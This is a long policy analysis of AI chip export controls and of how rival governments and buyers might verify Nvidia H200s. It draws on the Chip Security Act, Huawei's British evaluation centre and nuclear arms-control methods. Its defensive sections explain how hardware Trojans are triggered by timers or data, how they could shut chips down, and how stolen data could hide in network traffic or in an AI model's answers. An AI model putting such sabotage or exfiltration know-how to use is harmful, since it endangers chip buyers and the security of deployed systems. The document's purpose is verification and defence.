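### Does the bill rule out a kill switch?

The June text of the Act doesn't prohibit kill switches. It says only that nothing in the section should be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) It also leaves the Secretary's other powers to enforce export controls unchanged. The Center for AI Safety goes further than this text when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

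Under the same clause, the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This fits the supporters' argument that a software or firmware update would be enough. It also addresses part of an early objection from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, which warned in 2025 that chips would need extra components and more power.

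The group was more worried that the 2025 Senate bill would lead to a kill switch, because it directed officials to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The June text instead calls for a study of ways to prevent tampering. That is an improvement for anyone worried about remote shutdown, but the worry still has some basis. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Under the bill, the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A government able to refuse that licence would have much of the power of a kill switch.

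The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, and demand that information from companies in the supply chain. That is more access than supporters implied when they assured buyers that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. Beijing cited American location proposals when it summoned Nvidia in 2025, so such a register is unlikely to reassure it.

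### The case for checks, and the case against

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast argued for the Act by saying that a country that sells advanced AI chips abroad has to be confident that the Chinese military won't get them (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety adds that without the Act's checks, Washington must either limit what it sells to countries where smuggling is common or accept that many chips will leak to China, and that with them it could safely sell more to trusted partners.

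Chipmakers doubt that the checks would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility study. In March 2026 the SIA described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is an SIA member, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, which relays the interview, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the remark. Foster has an interest in presenting the technology as ready, but the H100 demonstration makes his account easy to believe.

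It is much easier to show that an H100 can answer a landmark than that the system would work well for a million chips. If 1% of them failed to reply in a given week because of maintenance, network faults or ordinary storage, BIS or the companies would have to account for 10,000 chips that hadn't replied, and the smuggled ones would be hidden among them. As the industry says, nobody has shown how this would work at scale. But the bill's June text now begins with the kind of study the industry asked for, so the lack of evidence is a better argument for testing the system in stages than for rejecting the bill.

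The trade bodies also point out that many data centres are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. The Center for AI Safety replies that their operators could use audits or confirmations instead of signals. However, a periodic audit is vulnerable to the kind of deception prosecutors allege in the dummy-server case. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can move incriminating machines in or out beforehand. Auditors could also ask each GPU for a signed identity on the spot, which would be much harder to fake than labels.

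The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects on security grounds, arguing that a compulsory location feature would give hackers something new to attack and could end up on chips used by American hospitals and government agencies. The Center for AI Safety replies that the feature would use the authentication already built into the chips and would have no access to customers' data. The June text also exempts chips in the United States. These points address the fear of a deliberate backdoor well, but they address the fear of a software mistake less completely, because the exemption wouldn't protect American users if Nvidia shipped the same faulty firmware everywhere.

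The critics are also right that a location doesn't reveal who controls a chip. A GPU in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company, and a location check would return the same result either way. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the December bill would separately require licences for remote access to AI chips. That requirement is sensible because a company that can rent computing power remotely doesn't need to smuggle the hardware.

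Even a perfect location system would add little for H200s that are already in China legally. These chips are supposed to be there, so Washington mainly wants to know which company has them and in which building. Of the mechanisms in the June text, only an on-site audit could reliably establish that in a crowded city, and the auditors would need permission to enter a Chinese data centre.

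## Who may inspect the chips, and could both sides trust one inspection?

Chinese officials and buyers can open an H200 once it is in China, but they don't have the design to compare it with, and Nvidia, which does, is one of the parties they suspect. No inspection in use today would satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades, and some of their methods would help with AI chips.

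Each party's access is roughly as follows. The signing keys are the private keys with which Nvidia approves firmware.

| Party | Legal authority | The physical chip | Design files | Signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Owns the design; no general right to inspect after a sale | Before sale, and units that customers return | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC and the packagers | Their contracts with Nvidia | During manufacture | The layout, without an explanation of what each part does | None known |
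| US laboratory | The exporter's contract, under the January rule | Any unit it samples while the shipment is in the United States | Only what the exporter supplies | No |
| BIS and US customs | Export and customs law | Any shipment while it is in the United States | None known, though BIS could ask | No |
| Chinese customs | Customs law, which lets officers open goods and take samples | Units that enter the mainland | No | No |
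| CAC | Summonses and cybersecurity reviews | Units that a buyer or customs provides | Whatever Nvidia agrees to submit | No |
| Buyer | Ownership | Complete, after delivery | Public documents only | No |

Only Nvidia could compare a finished H200 with everything it is supposed to contain. TSMC could compare the die with the layout it received. The CAC has publicly expressed doubt about the chips, though neither company has. It could have engineers X-ray boards and destructively examine dies, but they would have no reliable way to tell whether an unfamiliar circuit belonged there.

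Chinese law does little to close this gap. Geopolitechs reported in July 2025 that the CAC can summon a network operator when it finds a significant security risk, and that the operator must then fix the problem. Regulators can also require a company that handles personal information to hire a professional institution to audit it. Both powers suit a company that runs a data centre better than they suit a foreign company that designs chips.

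A cybersecurity review, which Micron failed in 2023, is a stronger tool. The review system includes 13 ministries, and if a member thinks a product may affect national security, the review office can ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, to approve an investigation. Beijing could threaten a ban like Micron's to make disclosure a condition of selling in China, but it has little power to force engineers in California or Taiwan to hand over their files.

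### Why the design stays with the sellers

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the layout secret, since Chinese chipmakers compete with it. The layout also reflects TSMC's manufacturing methods, so Nvidia probably couldn't release it without TSMC's agreement.

American law is a second barrier. The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed licensing only for "commodities", meaning hardware. The information needed to develop or produce a chip counts as "technology", which needs its own licence. Even if Nvidia wanted to show the H200's layout to a Chinese inspector, BIS would probably refuse a licence.

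Disclosing chip designs might harm chipmakers less than it appears to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, and that customers might have more confidence in a product whose design outsiders had examined. This is a weak argument for releasing the whole layout, because a complete and current copy would be worth far more to a competitor than stolen fragments. It is more persuasive for a small part of the chip, such as the security processor.

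### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Britain faced the same problem with the roles reversed when its telephone companies used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and its government wanted to know whether it was safe. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes an elaborate compromise. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products they examined. The NCSC's chief executive also chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters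 was not interfering. British security officials approved the building, and Huawei approved it as a place to keep all its source code, the form of software that programmers write and read.

The staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

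However, the staff couldn't show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions built from source code, so the staff tried to build the software themselves and compare the result with Huawei's released version. More than eight years after the centre opened, they had a repeatable build for only one product, and no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators couldn't use.

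Huawei's build process was the main obstacle. The virtual machines it used often contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. The board concluded that until Huawei fixed the process, it couldn't be confident that the deployed code was built from the reviewed code.

Huawei did make progress. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the company supplied eight product builds in 2020 that met the NCSC's requirement. Huawei also promised to do the same for official releases of all the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. A government with real leverage can evidently get this kind of evidence from a foreign supplier, though it took Britain a decade. The board had also pointed out in 2019 that a match does not show whether the code is secure.

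By this time American sanctions were making the centre's work harder. The United States had put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on a trade blacklist in 2019, and Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. In May 2020 the United States had also tightened its export rules. The NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products, and in July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027.

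A similar centre for Nvidia would put engineers vetted by the Chinese state in a building that Nvidia owned, where they could read the H200's firmware. They could build the firmware from source and check that it gave the measurements the chip reports during attestation. Checking the silicon would be much harder, because one microscope would need years to photograph an H200 die, while a computer can compare two firmware files in seconds. Even if Nvidia cooperated fully, the US government might refuse to license the disclosure, and the centre could then fail for the same reason as the British one.

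### Measuring devices that rivals share

Nuclear inspectors may need to measure a warhead's radiation to confirm that it is real. The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, must check that the measuring device won't reveal the weapon's design (certification). The inspectors must check that the host hasn't rigged the device (authentication). Each side wants to be the last to examine the device, because whoever has it last could alter it.

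Past treaties favoured the host by giving it access to the inspectors' equipment. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled practical details of the 1991 START treaty, agreed that inspectors would hand over one of almost every type of radiation equipment they used, for the host to buy or examine. Under New START, which ran from 2011 to February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with the inspectors present, and kept it in its own building between uses, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

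The inspectors then did little more than check that the detector responded to a known radioactive source. This was tolerable because they only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object wasn't nuclear. A treaty that required inspectors to measure warheads would need much stronger checks of the detector.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a fairer method based on random selection:

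1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspectors study the copy they took home in any way they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy and use it for the inspection.

The host can examine every copy but can't know which one the inspectors will use. Suppose the inspectors randomly pick one of ten copies to use and another to take home, where their study would reveal any tampering. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will find out. The host's best choice is to rig five. The probability that the inspectors then use a rigged copy and take home a good one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. The host also has a 50% chance of being caught, which should discourage most governments.

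This method requires the host to guard the copies until the inspection, and the inspectors to make sure that nobody swaps their chosen copies after the draw. MacArthur and colleagues warn that it could become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to work, which may be too optimistic for chip sales between the United States and China.

Their design rules would exclude an H200 because they require simple devices with as few functions as possible, no "black boxes" that one side doesn't understand, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy.

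Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, took simplicity much further by building an information barrier around an Apple IIe computer. An information barrier measures something secret and shows only whether it passes or fails. Hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit of the computer's 1970s processor, the 6502, which has 4,237 transistors. An H200 has about 19 million times as many. The device could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

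Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody in the 1970s would have hidden a backdoor for a use that didn't yet exist. This is a good argument for using old processors, though inspectors would still have to check that nobody had put a modern chip in an old package. A 1970s processor can't do an H200's work, but it might be able to run a simple device that monitors one.

Vavrek and colleagues tested a method that needs less knowledge of the device. Before giving a detector to the host, the inspectors record how it responds to a secret series of random settings. When they get the detector back, they repeat the series and look for differences. One of the attacks they tried would make a detector double-count 10% of the radiation during the hour-long inspection, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its material would look complete. Testing with random clock settings can expose this. The method detected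 both kinds of tampering they tried, but they still call authentication an open problem. A chip buyer could use the method only if someone the buyer trusted had tested the H200 before any suspect handled it. Like other tests, the method would also seldom trigger a hardware Trojan.

### Choosing H200s at random

Suppose 10,000 H200 modules reach a buyer's warehouse in China after the American test. The buyer randomly chooses 20 to take apart and another 64, enough for eight servers, for its most sensitive work. The other 9,916 do ordinary work. At an assumed $30,000 each, losing the 20 dismantled modules would cost $600,000, or 0.2% of the order's price.

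The buyer should wait to draw its sample until everyone it suspects has finished handling the shipment. If it announced its choice while the modules were still in the United States, someone there could leave the 20 it had chosen alone and alter others.

Suppose also that the buyer's engineers would recognise any altered module they took apart.

| Altered modules among 10,000 | Chance that at least one is among the 20 taken apart | Chance that at least one is among the 64 for sensitive work |
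|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 18% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who altered ten modules would probably escape notice but would also probably miss the sensitive servers. For about an even chance of reaching them, the attacker would have to alter roughly 100 modules and accept an 18% risk of exposure. Random selection therefore forces the attacker to tamper with many more modules, which is harder to do secretly.

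It gives the rest of the data centre much less protection. In the arms-control example, the inspectors use one device and study another, so the host takes a large risk if it tries to rig the one they use. The chip buyer, however, uses almost everything it buys. If ten altered modules arrived, there would be a 98% chance that all ten ended up in service, and an attacker might be satisfied with whatever ordinary data they processed.

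Engineers who took apart 20 modules could find added parts or signs of resoldering. They could still miss a hidden circuit present in all 20 dies if they had no trusted layout to compare them with, and they would learn nothing about firmware installed on the other modules.

Having 20 dies would at least speed up the imaging. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding each copy of a chip down to a different layer and photographing all the layers at once. This works for a change that every chip shares, such as one made to TSMC's masks. It could miss a change to only one of the 20, because the engineers might not photograph the affected layer of that chip.

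The buyer probably wouldn't need Nvidia's permission to take the chips apart, unless the sales contract forbids it. China's rules on chip layouts, like America's, let people reproduce a layout to analyse it. The US government might still object that the photographs would help Chinese competitors, and it would want evidence that the buyer had destroyed the 20 chips rather than resold them.

The two governments wouldn't have to agree on one set of tests, because they are looking for different things. The American laboratory would test for excess performance and give the buyer a list of serial numbers and seals. The buyer would then test its own sample from the same shipment for tampering. Neither side would have to trust the other's results. This seems the most practical form of joint inspection for the H200, and it needs no new technology. However, the January rule doesn't provide for it.

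### A neutral laboratory

A laboratory that neither government controlled could go further. Nvidia would give it the layout in confidence, the buyer would send it randomly chosen chips, and the laboratory would report only whether the chips matched the layout. This would apply the idea of an information barrier to a chip's design, because the buyer could have its chips compared with the real layout without seeing it.

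No such laboratory appears to exist for AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely hard to find or create a body that all the major powers trusted to inspect AI hardware. Baker and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They expect countries to trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's, but warn that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities. As a compromise, they suggest a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

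Both sides would also have to trust the computers that compared the photographs with the layout. Arms-control specialists have not solved that problem even for much simpler devices. Kütt and Glaser wrote that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted information barrier.

If the buyer suspects Nvidia, the laboratory also has to check the design for backdoors. It must check whether the layout does what the engineers' code describes, and then whether the code contains anything harmful. Baker and colleagues list the first task as an open research problem. A neutral laboratory would therefore be much more useful against a dishonest foundry than a dishonest designer.

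### Hardware that both sides could check

Some researchers want to give rival countries new hardware that both sides can trust, mostly for future agreements on how countries use AI chips. Like an H200 buyer, these researchers can't assume that the chip's designer is honest.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with taps that record the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

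The built-in features exist today, but they have a poor security record. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices can be simple, which is an important advantage for rivals. Both sides could use the same published design, scan every device and take apart a random sample, much as MacArthur and colleagues proposed for radiation detectors. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Sensors can only estimate what a chip is doing. Most of the technical problems had received little or no research by early 2025.

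The methods that rely on people could start soonest, and could help with one of the hardest threats to the H200, a secret change to the chip's masks. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a mask change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A secret change would therefore create several potential whistleblowers. This offers some protection against a lone saboteur at TSMC, but less against a government that could order a few senior staff to keep quiet.

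Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving would pass through this guarantee processor, whose design anyone could study. The enclosure would erase the secret keys inside if someone tried to open it. The design would appeal to a buyer worried about spying mainly because a circuit hidden in the AI chip would have to send its data through a processor that the buyer could inspect.

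The flexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Every party would also have to be satisfied with the guarantee processor's supply chain, so the buyer would still have to verify a chip, though a much smaller one.

The enclosure may be hardest to accept politically because it can also enforce rules. The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip from working if the owner didn't install regular updates, and a group of states could control the rules it enforces. Beijing would probably see this as the remote shutdown it already fears, and Nvidia opposes kill switches of any kind. Baker and colleagues warn that a rival could abuse such controls, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. China would find it easier to accept a version that only reported what the chip was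 doing, but Washington would find that version less useful.

Open-design security processors are more mature. Manufacturers already produce chips based on OpenTitan, a published design from a group that includes Google. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, another design, for use inside data-centre chips. One expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems.

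However, a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Huawei's centre had a similar problem with source code. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to confirm that the open processor controlled the rest of the chip and wasn't a decoy. They could do this more easily for a small security processor than for a whole accelerator, and Nvidia could publish the small processor's design without revealing how the rest of the chip works. But this would require a future product, because nobody can add a new security processor to an H200's die.

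## How can a buyer use chips it cannot fully verify?

A buyer can limit what a hidden function could do without knowing whether one exists. The most effective safeguard is to keep the chips off the internet, which makes spying very difficult. This protects much less against sabotage, because a chip could shut down or corrupt its results without any outside contact. The alternative is to refuse the hardware, as American, European and Chinese authorities have done with some foreign equipment.

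### What a hidden function needs

A hidden function needs an effect and usually a trigger, because testers are much more likely to notice a function that is always on. If it spies or tracks, it also needs a way to send out what it collects.

In *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, Sethumadhavan and colleagues divide the triggers in digital circuits into timers, single pieces of input data and sequences of inputs. A timer suits an attack on an isolated network because nobody has to send it anything. It can also be tiny. On a chip running at one billion cycles per second, a 40-bit counter runs out after about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the wait, so a 56-bit counter would take more than two years.

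Even a designer can't rule out such additions by searching a design for every possible malicious change, because the search would take an unfeasible amount of computing, according to Trippel, Shin and colleagues in *Bomberman*.

### Cutting the connection

If a data centre has no outside connection, nobody can send its chips a shutdown command over the internet, and the chips can't use the network to report their location or send out data. Staff would still have to check for implants that contain their own radios, although metal racks block much of their signal.

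Isolation is inconvenient because staff have to carry in data and software, engineers elsewhere can't use the machines, and attestation can't include an online check for revoked certificates. The H200s in Hong Kong can't be fully isolated if engineers on the mainland are to use them.

Disconnecting a chip could also trigger a shutdown. Readers of Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) discussed a chip that needs regular "stay alive" messages and stops working if they cease. One reader thought such a scheme would be obvious, but another suggested that the chip could wait a few years before failing quietly. A buyer could disconnect a few chips for several months before relying on the rest, but this would only reveal a shutdown that happens within those months.

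### Watching what leaves

A buyer who needs some network connection can block all outgoing traffic except approved types to approved addresses. This should catch an implant that tries to contact an unfamiliar server. The monitoring equipment should come from a supplier other than Nvidia, which also makes network cards and switches. Staff have to investigate false alarms, and a hidden function could still conceal data inside approved traffic.

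Language models offer plenty of room to hide data in their answers, since they can often phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and hides a copy of the model in its answers. A model normally picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, the seed. A separate, trusted machine can therefore repeat the calculation with the same seed and flag words that the model should not have picked. Checking a finished answer is much faster than writing it, because the machine can process all the words at once.

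Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this check would slow the theft of a model at least 100-fold. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, an attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check. A 100-fold slowdown would extend that to about 100 days, by which time the model might be worth much less. The check would do little to protect small secrets, because the attacker could still take about 10 gigabytes a day and an encryption key may be only 32 bytes.

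### Fixed firmware and regular restarts

A buyer can record the measurements of approved firmware and take a machine out of service if they change. This guards against someone adding a shutdown function in a later update. The buyer also has to keep the driver version the same, because the driver loads some of the GPU's firmware.

A buyer should install new firmware on a few test machines first. Most of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so the buyer would review it mainly by watching those machines and confirming that customers in other countries received the same version. This comparison would expose a version made for one customer. The review delays security fixes, though the delay matters less on an isolated cluster. Keeping to an approved version also doesn't help if that version already contains a hidden function, or if the function is in the chip's circuits.

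Regular restarts can defeat some timers. Sethumadhavan and colleagues propose cutting power to parts of a chip before they have run longer than engineers tested them, which resets any ordinary counter. A buyer could similarly run each chip for a two-week trial, then switch it off briefly every week. If each restart took an hour, the buyer would lose about 0.6% of the computing time. However, malicious firmware could still track time by saving the count in permanent memory or reading the date from the server.

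A designer can also disguise the inputs so that a data trigger never arrives in the expected form. Suppose a circuit squares numbers and a particular number x sets off the hidden function. The designer can multiply x by a random number y, let the circuit square the result and then divide by y². The answer is still x², but the circuit never receives x. Sethumadhavan and colleagues built a small processor with protections of this kind, which added less than 8% to its area. A buyer can't add them to a finished H200, and disguising the data on another processor would be very slow because a model's intermediate results, which normally stay on the GPU, would have to move between the two.

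### Checking results on another maker's chips

A buyer can rerun a random sample of the work on another maker's chips. This could reveal a function that corrupts results, provided the suspect chip can't detect which pieces of work the buyer will check. If the results disagree, Sethumadhavan and colleagues suggest moving the work to the other maker's hardware and resuming from the last good state.

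Genuine, untampered chips also give slightly different results. *H2* (2025), a paper on training with mixed hardware, explains that chips from different makers may add the numbers in a matrix multiplication in different orders. The order matters because computers round as they go. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it added from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the two 4s first.

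The buyer therefore has to allow a small difference, and an attacker could hide tampering within it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compared training on Nvidia's Hopper chips with training on other GPUs. The average difference in loss, a measure of the model's error, stayed within one-thousandth. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier paper on the same family of models, warns that small differences can add up to significant ones over a long run. Comparing short stretches of work from the same starting point therefore makes more sense than comparing the results of two complete runs.

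### More than one supplier

A buyer that splits its work between two suppliers can keep using one supplier's chips if the other's are shut down. Splitting the work doesn't prevent spying, and it gives the buyer two companies to worry about.

Mixing chips from different makers may slow training only modestly. *HetCCL* (2026) trained a small language model on one Nvidia server and one from another maker, and each step took 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers. A test on two servers is weak evidence about a cluster of more than a thousand servers, where communication takes up more of the time. Engineers also have to maintain separate software for each type of chip.

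A buyer can also keep its most sensitive work off the suspect chips. Those chips can't leak data they never process, though they can still fail. The buyer needs enough trusted chips for the sensitive work and staff who reliably separate it from other work.

### One cluster, two jobs

Suppose a company buys 10,000 H200s to train a model, at an assumed $30,000 each, or $300 million. It disconnects the cluster from outside networks, except for a one-way link that brings in data, and saves the model every hour. It also repeats a random 1% of the work on another maker's chips, which takes about as much computing power as 100 H200s provide.

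If a hidden function corrupts k separate pieces of work, and a check always recognises a wrong result, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of catching at least one corrupted piece is 1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. The check should therefore catch persistent sabotage but would probably miss a single error, which may do little harm in a long training run.

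The company then connects the same cluster to a public chatbot. The company can put other servers between the GPUs and the internet, but users' questions still have to reach the GPUs and the answers still have to get back to the users.

| Threat | Isolated training | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command from outside | No network route | Could arrive inside a customer's question |
| Shutdown by timer | Loses up to an hour of work, and perhaps the chips | Service stops at once |
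| Trigger hidden in data | Attacker must get it into the training data | Any customer can try to send it |
| Leaking data | Very difficult without an accomplice | Can hide in ordinary answers |
| Corrupted results | Spot checks catch frequent errors | Customers may receive errors before a check finds them |

Isolation helps most against leaks. If a timer permanently disabled every H200, the isolated company would still lose $300 million of hardware and have to wait for replacements. It would also have to be careful with the finished model, because a hidden function in the chips could in principle conceal training data in the model's numerical weights. An attacker could then collect the data if the company published the model, as many Chinese developers do.

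Beijing reportedly prefers Chinese chips for inference. Besides interruptions, another possible security reason is the greater danger of leaks from a public service.

### Refusing the hardware

Governments often exclude equipment they distrust without publicly showing that it contains a hidden function. American law has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment since 2019. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new equipment from the two Chinese companies in 2022. Congress has made nearly $5 billion available to help smaller telephone companies replace the equipment they had already installed from the two companies.

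The European Commission proposed a broader law in January 2026. Suppliers would be assessed partly on how likely a foreign government is to make them disrupt their service or add concealed vulnerabilities, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). A supplier could therefore fail the assessment because of its government's influence, even if an inspection found nothing wrong with its products. Euronews (2026) reported that the proposal covers data centres and cloud services as well as telephone networks.

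The same proposal keeps voluntary certificates for products that meet security standards. Europe would therefore test equipment for technical weaknesses but could also exclude a supplier for reasons that testing cannot assess.

Removing equipment is expensive and politically difficult. The European Commission proposed a 36-month deadline for replacing risky suppliers, but EU governments wanted the deadline to take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reported that the heads of 17 European telecoms companies warned the cost could divert money from new networks. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and the companies would pay for the replacements, so both have an interest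 in making this argument. Several governments also questioned whether the EU has the legal power to act, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 advances amid member states concerns over EU competence* (2026).

In early December, EU governments dropped a plan to label whole countries as cybersecurity risks, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban equipment from individual companies (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*).

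China has applied similar restrictions to foreign AI chips. In late 2025 it told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips, according to two anonymous sources cited in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

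By June 2026 China was also drafting plans for a national data-centre network that would cost about $295 billion and use 80% domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Private companies have more freedom, but those seeking H200s would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, Feng (2026) reported in July in *Game-changer?*.

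### Safeguards or exclusion?

Excluding chips it cannot fully verify protects a buyer against leaks, shutdown and corrupted results from those chips. It also ends the buyer's dependence on their maker for new ones. Using the chips with safeguards leaves some risk of those three problems, and the buyer has to keep paying for the safeguards. But excluding the chips is practical only if the buyer can get enough others.

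China can't yet easily exclude foreign chips that it cannot fully verify. Analysts quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55% in 2025. They also said that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity and that some buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 have made exclusion even harder by restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which supplied roughly 30% of their AI computing power.

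A company training a commercial model is probably better off using an isolated H200 cluster than waiting a long time for domestic chips. Excluding imported chips makes more sense for intelligence work, where even a small leak could be disastrous, and for essential services that can't tolerate a sudden shutdown.

Excluding Nvidia wouldn't remove the risk of a hidden function, because a domestic chip could contain one too. But Beijing could order a Chinese designer to hand over its files, and it could question the designer's engineers.
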